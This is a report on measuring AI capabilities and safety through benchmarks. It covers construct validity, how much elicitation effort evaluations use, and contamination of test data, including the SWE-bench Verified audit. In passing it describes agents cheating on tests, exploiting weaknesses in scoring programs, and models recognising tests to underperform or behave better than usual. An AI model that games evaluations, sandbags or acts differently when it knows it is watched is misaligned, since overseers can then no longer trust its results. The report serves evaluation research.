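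An evaluator has to check the scoring against the definition of the construct, and not only for consistency. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the prompts from five safety benchmarks, then scored every response with all five benchmarks' methods. On the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own method marked about 97% of responses as unsafe, while the method from JailbreakBench marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench looks for specific harmful details. Either rule could be right for some purpose, but a reader who sees only "unsafe rate" can't tell which rule the evaluator used. A scorer may also check only part of the work, in which case the score is no evidence about the rest. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026)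 gives the example of checking whether a script runs but not the state in which it leaves the system.

The evaluator can then check whether scores agree with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, "reasoning" tests agreed with "knowledge" tests about as well as with each other, so the scores give little reason to treat the two as separate abilities. In a regression, a shared score format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

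These results show a problem but not always its source. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of a supposed construct disagree, the fault could be in either test or in the construct. Desai and colleagues accept this, and note that a broad concept such as bias may have parts that don't correlate. Comparing tests can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, and its results agreed far more with those of other over-refusal tests than with those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that this kind of check doesn't depend on one generation of models.

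Finally, the evaluator narrows the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka have the evaluator repeat the steps for the narrower claim, which may need different evidence. Narrowing the claim is probably the easiest improvement for most evaluators to make. It can also be the least welcome, because "good at grade-school arithmetic problems" is less impressive than "good at reasoning."

### From a quiz about Maria and John to a hiring decision

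Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 95% of the items correctly on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and concludes that an employer can use the model to screen job applicants with little risk of discrimination. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. In one BBQ item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable," and the last is correct.

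Written out in Kane's way, the developer's argument has five links.

| Link | From | To | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The option the model chose | A mark of right or wrong | The answer key is correct and the program reads the answers properly |
| Generalization | Accuracy on these items | Accuracy on all items of this kind | The model has not trained on the items, and they are a fair sample |
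| Interpretation | Accuracy on items of this kind | Little social bias | A biased model would do worse, and other abilities don't explain the scores |
| Extrapolation | Little bias on short questions | Little bias when screening applicants | The tendency carries over to a different task and a complete product |
| Use | Little bias when screening | The employer can rely on the product | The remaining errors are tolerable, and someone catches the serious ones |

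The scoring link is sound, because a program can easily compare a chosen option with the answer key. Generalization is less secure because BBQ's items are public, and the developer would need to show that the model hadn't learned them in training.

The argument fails where it interprets the answers as a measure of bias. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and it may answer "not answerable" because it lacks the stereotype or because it has the stereotype but still infers that the passage doesn't settle the question. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This finding would not be conclusive on its own, because the bias benchmarks agree poorly among themselves, but together with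 the wording of the items it makes a strong case against that interpretation. A developer could probably raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning without changing its biases.

Even if that link were repaired, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the extrapolation also fails. An employer wants a ranking of applicants, so the model can't respond "not answerable." The employer would also be using a product with its own instructions and document-reading software, while the developer tested the model alone. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that people hide gaps of this kind by using the same broad noun, in this case "bias," for both what was tested and what is concluded. Reynolds's example is legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because of how they were built. A later evaluation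 found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The last link connects the interpretation of scores to their use. Kane held that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use. For example, a test might correctly show that a model has little bias, but the model could still be a bad choice for an employer who has nobody to review its decisions.

The BBQ result supports only the claim that the model can usually tell when a short passage doesn't support an answer about a person. To support a claim about hiring, the developer could give the finished product pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. That test would provide much better evidence, but it would replace the BBQ result rather than build on it.

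### How often benchmark designers make the argument

BBQ may not be a typical example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on this, with a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three leading language processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for "benchmark" with "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that were off topic, had no empirical benchmark or needed audio or video, which left 522. 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

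The reviewers answered questions about how each paper's authors defined the phenomenon (Bean and colleagues' word for the construct), chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims. Nearly every paper was weak in at least one of these areas. The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist.

| Recommendation | What the checklist asks for | What the reviewers found |
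|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, its scope and its parts | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Controls for unrelated skills and answer formats | 21.1% required a structured format, which can itself be hard for models |
| Build a representative data set | A sampling strategy and checks on item quality | 12.3% used only data that was readily at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part |
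| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Comparison with the original data set | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Tests for leaks and a set of unpublished items | – |
| Use statistics to compare models | Sample size, with reasons, and uncertainty | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyze errors | Common failures and whether unrelated skills explain them | – |
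| Justify construct validity | Reasons for the tasks and metrics, and their limitations | 53.4% presented evidence of validity |

Some of the faults are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Designers also seem to seldom check their scores against anything else. Only 35.2% compared the results with benchmarks of similar phenomena, 31.2% compared them with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

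Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It does well on definition and on sampling, since its designers had people write the problems from scratch. But it has no error analysis, and models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. The researchers judge it generally valid for grade-school math but think that using it as evidence of "logical reasoning" needs more support. An auditor could use this verdict because it separates the claim that the evidence supports from the one it doesn't.

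The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out most of the tests that AI companies and government institutes run on new models, including the cyber ranges. It also records only what designers wrote, and a benchmark could still be good even if its designers never discussed validity.

The most interesting result for auditing may be how closely the reviewers agreed with each other. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were experts in the field with a shared list of questions. Auditors with only the principle to guide them would presumably agree less.

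### Kearns's attempt to measure validity

Cronbach and Meehl considered measuring construct validity with a number, which would make agreement easier. They thought testers could rarely calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, but could sometimes set limits. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition isn't creativity, so at least 16% of the reliable variation (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does involve creativity, at least 36% is tentatively relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

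In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns, the second author of the benchmark review, had the more ambitious aim of extracting general capabilities from a large table of scores. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

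Social scientists usually approach such a table with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its level on each of a few hidden capabilities, L records how strongly each capability affects each subtask, and e is error. Computer scientists more often use scaling laws, which predict scores from the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. A variant called observational scaling laws condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and predicts other scores from those. Kearns argues that factor models leave out model size, so the main "capability" they find largely reflects size, and that observational scaling laws don't account for measurement error.

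The structured capabilities model combines the two. It keeps the equation above but lets capabilities depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), w is how much each capability grows with size, and ε is whatever size doesn't explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve along which scores usually rise.

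In an ordinary factor model of the unscaled scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some common sense, and multi-step tracking. The structured model also did better on two standard indices that reward fit and penalize complexity.

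Kearns credits this improvement partly to including size, but the results don't support that very well. A version with the rescaled scores but no size term split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The size term made the absolute fit slightly worse, and the new factors still correlate with size.

Kearns also tested prediction. For each subtask in turn, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average gain came from one subtask.

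The method is still useful because it tests whether scores correlate in the way a theory of capabilities would predict. But an auditor can't use it to determine whether "reasoning" is the right name for a factor, since Kearns named the factors after seeing them. It also requires results from a great many models on the same tests, which an auditor with one new model and one custom-built cyber range doesn't have. All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice puzzles, so the analysis doesn't cover safety or agentic work.

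### Whether an auditor can certify it

One could conclude from this literature that no auditor can certify construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl told testers not to conclude that a test "is valid." Messick called validation a continuing process, so there is no obvious point at which an auditor could sign a report. Cizek, a testing specialist, complains that the field has no clear and broadly accepted definition of validity, its most important term. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes a teacher of measurement who finds that few students leave the class confident that they could evaluate validity, even when choosing a test. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. If psychologists have taught the principle for about seventy years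 and seldom applied it fully, it may be optimistic to expect more of AI auditors.

The objection is right about certifying tests. But an auditor has the narrower job of examining one claim and the evidence for it, and can ask the evaluator to write out the whole argument. Reynolds proposes checking such an argument link by link. The auditor describes the start and end of each link in terms of the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, then checks whether the end of one link matches the start of the next. The auditor marks each link as supported, defeated or unresolved.

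In the hiring example, the test measures whether a model picks the correct option in short quiz questions, but the claim is about which job applications lead to an interview when a finished product screens them. An auditor can see that these don't match, and that the developer offered nothing to connect them, without a theory of bias. An auditor can also use the procedure to catch a subtler mistake. An employer's study of its own human reviewers and a benchmark study might both be excellent, but they can't be combined into an argument if the reviewers were checking a different product.

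The reply works better for missing links than for weak ones. Two auditors could agree that a developer had supplied a correlation with another test but disagree about whether it was high enough. They could also miss a rival explanation that nobody had written down. Desai and colleagues suspected that BBQ measured reasoning, partly because an earlier statistical analysis had suggested this, and an auditor who hadn't come across the idea might have accepted the test's label. Reynolds demonstrates the procedure on a case with hypothetical results, so there is no evidence yet on how consistently different auditors would apply it.

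An auditor can reach a conclusion even though validation never ends, provided the conclusion names the claim, the version of the system, the use and the date. Kane notes that interpretations and uses change over time, and that the evidence they need changes with them. If the employer later used the same product to set salaries, the auditor's earlier conclusion would still hold for screening, but the employer would need a new argument for that use.

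## Recording and standardizing elicitation effort

A test that measures the right construct can still give a misleading score if the evaluator runs the model badly. Performance depends on the prompt, the tools, the token budget and several other settings, so a score describes a model together with its settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without those settings is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited academic papers that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine and law. Among those covering reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full-text papers and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

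### How far a score can move

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the standard agent framework, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same effort in a framework that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, and that run cost about a third less.

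Reasoning effort greatly affected the score in one framework and hardly changed it in the other. At low effort, the standard score fell to 17.5%, while the score with OpenAI's features was still 98.0%. More effort didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% in the standard framework with reasoning off, twice its score at low effort. An evaluator who varies a setting in one framework and sees no change can't assume that it has no effect in others.

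Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on how the test is given. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions in 26 ways, varying the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of reading the answer. Some evaluators use the answer the model writes, and others use the option to which it assigns the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. Four models came first at least once, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, and the other two won once each, by one question and by three.

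For agents, the token budget has received the most attention. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

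Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the growth trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

The number of attempts and the feedback between them also affect a model's score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and counted an item as solved if any of the model's answers was right. Repeated attempts added 9.3 points to the score without feedback, and 25.2 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was correct. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for a patient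 who wants a diagnosis.

Evaluators can easily overlook two other settings: whether the model's safeguards are on, and which provider (the company whose computers run the model) serves it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results, obtained with safeguards off, do not reflect performance in public deployment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or with its weights stored at lower precision. It advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, which could mean they are testing a degraded copy.

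### Tuning the settings without inflating the score

Since the defaults may be poor, evaluators usually have to experiment. AISI has standardized how its teams do this with a checklist, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline, decide in advance what type of analysis they are doing, and run a small pilot study. They fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it and can see how much the team tried. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms.

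Building on AISI's protocol, the Network recommends dividing the test items into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators first read an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items closely to see how the model behaves. They then try out prompts and other settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, and log every configuration they tried and why they chose the final one. Finally, they freeze that configuration and run it on an evaluation set, the remaining 20–30%, which they did not look at during tuning. They report only the score from this final run as the result.

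An example shows why the last set has to be separate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. A model gets 30 of them right and 30 wrong whatever the prompt, and on the other 40 it has an even chance of being right with each new wording. No wording is better than any other, and on fresh items each would average 50%. If an evaluator tries 20 wordings on all 100 items and reports the highest score, that score will average about 56% through luck alone. A slightly better model that would average 53%, tested once with a single prompt, would probably look worse than the first.

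If the evaluator instead tunes on 75 items and runs the winning wording once on the other 25, the expected score goes back to 50%. But the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is then 10 points, compared with 5 points for a single prompt on all 100 items. On a small benchmark, holding items back can therefore add more error than it removes, although the added error doesn't favor whoever tried the most prompts.

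This may be one reason the Evals-Consensus panel split over whether to require held-out items, while the Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most "common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The two disagree less than they seem to if the panelists who objected were against a universal requirement rather than the practice. The Network says that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share of the total. With 10,000 items, an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and report on the rest.

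Like other errors that raise scores, tuning on the reported items is less of a problem for a claim that a model cannot do something, because the model failed even with that advantage.

It is also hard to see how the three-way split would apply to some of the most important tests. The Last Ones, for example, is a single simulated network, so evaluators can't hold back 25% of it. In METR's (2024) example guidelines for testing autonomous abilities, evaluators develop the agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. An evaluator with one cyber range could similarly tune the agent on smaller hacking tasks and keep the range for the final run. But if the agent then fails on the range because of a trivial bug, the evaluator has to decide whether to fix the bug and run the test again.

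METR lets evaluators fix what it calls spurious failures even during the final test. These failures are weak evidence of the model's underlying ability and are easy to correct, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or a refusal that a small amount of training would remove. Evaluators must leave real failures alone at this stage, such as when the model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept. They can choose how to handle a middle group of failures, where a fix for one task might cause problems on others. For example, if an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step carefully, telling it to hurry could hurt its performance on other tasks.

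These categories leave some room for abuse, so METR suggests that an outsider read the transcripts of the final runs. The outsider would confirm that every failed run has an explanation, and that each failure was either a real limitation or one the evaluator had reasonably left unfixed. METR also says that evaluators should not use their discretion over excluding or repeating runs to lower the total score, which a developer has a reason to do if it wants to show its model is harmless.

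### Three ways to standardize effort

Standardizing elicitation can mean using identical settings for every model, putting equal effort into each model, or matching effort to a particular user or adversary. These approaches can produce different rankings. The hypothetical figures below show the share of hacking tasks that two models solve. Anyone can download and retrain Model A, while Model B is available only through its developer, with safeguards on.

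| What the evaluator standardizes | Model A | Model B | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings: the same prompt, tools and 2 million tokens | 40% | 30% | A does better than B in this configuration |
| Equal effort: 40 hours of tuning for each model, with safeguards off | 45% | 60% | B can do more than A after this much work by these evaluators |
| Effort matched to an adversary: a criminal group that can retrain A but can't get past B's safeguards | 55% | 5% | A is more useful than B to this group |

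All three results could be correct. A newspaper that concluded from the middle row that "B is the more dangerous model" would be wrong about this group, and a company that chose A because of the top row might have done better with B and a good engineer.

Identical settings are the easiest for an auditor to verify, which is why ARC Prize uses its standard framework to compare providers consistently. But they are not necessarily neutral, because somebody has to choose them. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open models the same answer-length limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3%, and no other model scored above 80.2%.

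These limits are tiny compared with those in agent tests, and part of the effect is that wordy models get cut off before they reach an answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3 32B was still unfinished 59.7% of the time at the largest limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it legitimate to measure either what a model can answer within a budget or what it can answer given enough tokens. The evaluator needs to say which one is being measured. Raising the limit can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. This happened on up to 19% of items, even after the researchers excluded the cut-off answers.

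When models need different prompts, giving each model equal elicitation effort is fairer than giving them all the same prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models under five prompting methods. Scoring them with the best-performing prompt instead of a fixed baseline raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. On three of them, a model with 4 billion parameters slightly overtook one with 70 billion.

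Unequal effort can do far more damage. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. In a deliberate worst case, the researchers gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst, and they could put any model in first place, even the one that had been last. When the others kept their default prompts, the effect was smaller, and one model rose from fifth place to third. A developer that publishes a table comparing its new model with its competitors' is often able to do either.

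Equal effort is hard to define because effort can be measured in staff hours, tokens or dollars, and equalizing one across models doesn't equalize the others. An agent framework may also reflect months of earlier work on one company's models. An auditor can confirm that the evaluator spent the same number of hours on each model, but will find it harder to confirm that the hours were equally useful.

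For claims about misuse, the standard for elicitation is what the attacker could do. AISI uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of malicious actors. Some developers have adopted the idea too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on whether its elicitation was comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. The developer promised to extrapolate from the resources used in testing to those available to the relevant actors, but the reviewers wanted more detail on those resources. METR had asked OpenAI for similar detail about the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss-120b.

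Stating the attacker's assumed resources can make it obvious that a test was too small. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens to save money would in effect assume that the attacker can't spend $10. Evaluations are still expensive because evaluators need to run many tasks several times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

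### Deciding when the effort is enough

Matching an adversary's resources determines how much money and skill to assume, but not whether the evaluator used them well. A model may still fail because the elicitation was weak. Evaluators have no agreed rule for when they have tried hard enough, only several partial ones.

One is to plot the score against the token budget and stop when the curve flattens. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on flatness. If y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) the score at half of it, the rate of improvement is

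g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They describe a curve as having weak remaining growth when g is below 1. By this measure, all six models they tested were still improving on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a computer's command line, at 10 million tokens. So were all ten models on AISI's short hacking tasks at 50 million.

The formula is less precise than it looks. Two of the pass-or-fail benchmarks had 100 tasks with five runs of each, or 500 runs per curve. If one run succeeds in the second half of the budget, the score rises by 0.2 points and g is about 0.7, so the curve counts as nearly flat. If two succeed, g is about 1.3 and the curve counts as rising. On FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark from which the researchers used only 12 tasks, a single late success gives a g of about 5.5. McFadyen and colleagues offer the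 threshold as a descriptive convention. If an auditor used it as a pass mark, one or two runs would often decide the result.

A flat curve can also make a model seem to have reached its limit when it hasn't, because the curve describes only one way of using the tokens. The clearest case is HealthBench, where raising the budget for a single long run from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of tasks solved (meaning scored above the median for all runs) rose from 50% to 78%. A user who can't tell which of the ten answers is best wouldn't get the full benefit, though a small pilot suggested that a model could do some of the choosing. Splitting the budget added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark.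 Evaluators should therefore try more than one way of using the budget before concluding that a model has reached its limit.

Another rule, from METR's guidelines, is based on the causes of failure. Evaluators keep improving the agent on the development tasks until they have fixed or patched every spurious failure. They can then stop if they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or if they have dealt with the five most important and new types keep appearing. This rule is specific enough for an outsider to check, and it directs effort to the problems the agent has. But the number five has no particular justification, and METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. Evaluators can also only deal with causes they recognize. If an agent fails because it lacks a tool that nobody thought of, they may mistake the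 failure for a real limitation.

Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that are already hopeless. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the question is what an attack would cost. The measure doesn't help with a claim that a model cannot do something, because it is undefined when there are no successes.

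Evaluators can also stop when their estimate is precise enough. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends runs when estimates are precise or stable. This is a good way to save money, but a precise estimate can still come from poor elicitation. A thousand runs with a broken browsing tool would give a very precise estimate that could understate what the model can do with a working one.

Task length offers a rough check on elicitation effort. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, and the fitted relationship implies that a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The data come from hacking and software tasks and vary considerably around this trend. Still, if an evaluator gave a one-hour task and a 20-hour task the same token budget, and the agent failed only the longer one, an auditor would have reason to suspect that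 the budget was too small.

None of these rules deals with a model that underperforms on purpose, which would need separate tests.

### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

Because no stopping rule is reliable, some guidance advises evaluators to assume they have missed something. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, recommends conservative thresholds. The developer would treat the model as dangerous at a capability level somewhat below the one that worries it, so that a modest failure of elicitation wouldn't matter. The developer would also give independent reviewers its account of the elicitation, with transcripts of individual runs.

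The margin has to be about as large as the likely error, and nobody has a good general estimate of that error. AISI says research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The larger token budget in AISI's later tests raised the estimated task length for the newest models about sevenfold, so a developer's seemingly cautious allowance of twice the measured length would have been far too low. Plotting score against effort can help, because an evaluator who sees a steep curve at the end of the test knows to leave a larger margin.

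METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. An auditor can't verify what evaluators believe, but other people can test the prediction behind it. METR suggests having another team try to beat the score and comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. If evaluators kept records of these tests, they would gradually learn how large the margins need to be, and auditors would learn whose declarations to trust.

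Even a sound judgment about effort can become outdated. As token prices fall, more people can afford larger token budgets, so an evaluator who has matched a test to an attacker with $1,000 may need to repeat it a year later on the same model. The next evaluator can check the log of settings to see what $1,000 bought the first time.

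## Controlling what a model knows about the test

An evaluator can log every setting and still get a misleading score, because the model may have more information about the test than the evaluator intended. Its training data may have included the questions. It may find the answers, or a weakness in the scoring program, while the test is running. Or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

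Only the first of these fits the usual definition of contamination. In late 2025, after studying how AI agents cheat, NIST described a second kind, "solution contamination," in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation that the test imitates. Evaluators can extend that comparison to all three cases. During a test, a model should have only the information it would have in the situation that the claim is about. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the fix, and a chatbot advising a worried parent usually has no evidence that the parent is invented.

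One rule can therefore cover all three, but they threaten different claims. Memorized answers and loopholes raise scores, so they mainly threaten claims that a model is good at something. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills could hold back and score lower, and one that recognizes a test of its conduct could behave better than usual. Recognition therefore most threatens claims that a model cannot or will not do something harmful, and it is also the hardest of the three to control.

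### Test content in the training data

Developers have searched training data for test items since the first very large language models. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI's researchers looked for long runs of words that appeared in both the training data and the test items. A bug had left some of these overlaps in the data, and retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers compared the model's scores on test items with and without overlaps.

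Such a text-overlap check takes a developer little effort, but most auditors can't run it because they don't have the training data. The check also misses reworded or translated questions, and answers the model learned from a different document.

Marker strings, also called canary strings, are meant to keep test items out of the training data. The benchmark's designers put a long random code in every file, and developers discard any document that contains it. This depends on developers applying the filter strictly and on everyone who copies the items also copying the code. A blog post that discusses a question probably won't include the code. A model that can recite the code has almost certainly trained on a marked file, but an auditor learns very little if it can't.

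Newly written parallel tests measure how much exposure to the old items affects scores, rather than the exposure itself. The evaluator writes new items to the same specification as the old ones and compares the results. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found that several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the most advanced models did about as well on both. The comparison is fair only if the new items are equally hard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that training on a benchmark's format, and not only its contents, may raise scores. A parallel test can miss this effect because it uses the same format, so a model that had practiced the format would do well on both versions.

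Evaluators can also use dated items, such as problems from a competition held after the developer finished collecting training data. This method is easy to explain and fairly easy to audit, as long as the developer reports the date honestly and accounts for any later rounds of training. But an item with a recent date may be a copy of an older one, and every item eventually becomes too old to use with the newest models. Dates also don't protect against an agent with internet access, and NIST points out that solution contamination can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

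The last control is to keep the test items private. It is the strongest of the five against training exposure, but it makes the test harder for outsiders to check, and recent experience with coding benchmarks suggests that tests need checking.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It has to write a change that passes tests it can't see, some of which check for the fix. OpenAI published this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each one.

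The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for unrequested features. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the solutions would have had trouble scoring much above 84%.

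OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, information found in the release notes. A text-overlap check could easily have missed this, because release notes may not share any long run of words with the test item. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks in one run, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

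The two faults made each other worse, because an overly strict test rejects a programmer's fix that differs from the original but accepts the original fix when a model remembers it. Auditors can therefore look for passes on items that nobody could reasonably pass with the information provided, since those passes need an explanation.

To find out the extent of the exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier.

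If a model recites a task this way, that is good evidence that it saw the task in training. Failing to recite the task is much weaker evidence that the model didn't see it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not report how many points this added to any model's score.

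OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. Many of these points may come from tasks whose tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass, but some could come from memory. An auditor who had approved the change of benchmark because SWE-Bench Pro was less contaminated would have been right about the contamination but would have missed the broken tasks.

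Marker strings could not have prevented most of this, because the problems and their fixes were public, without markers, before anyone made a benchmark from them.

### Blind data

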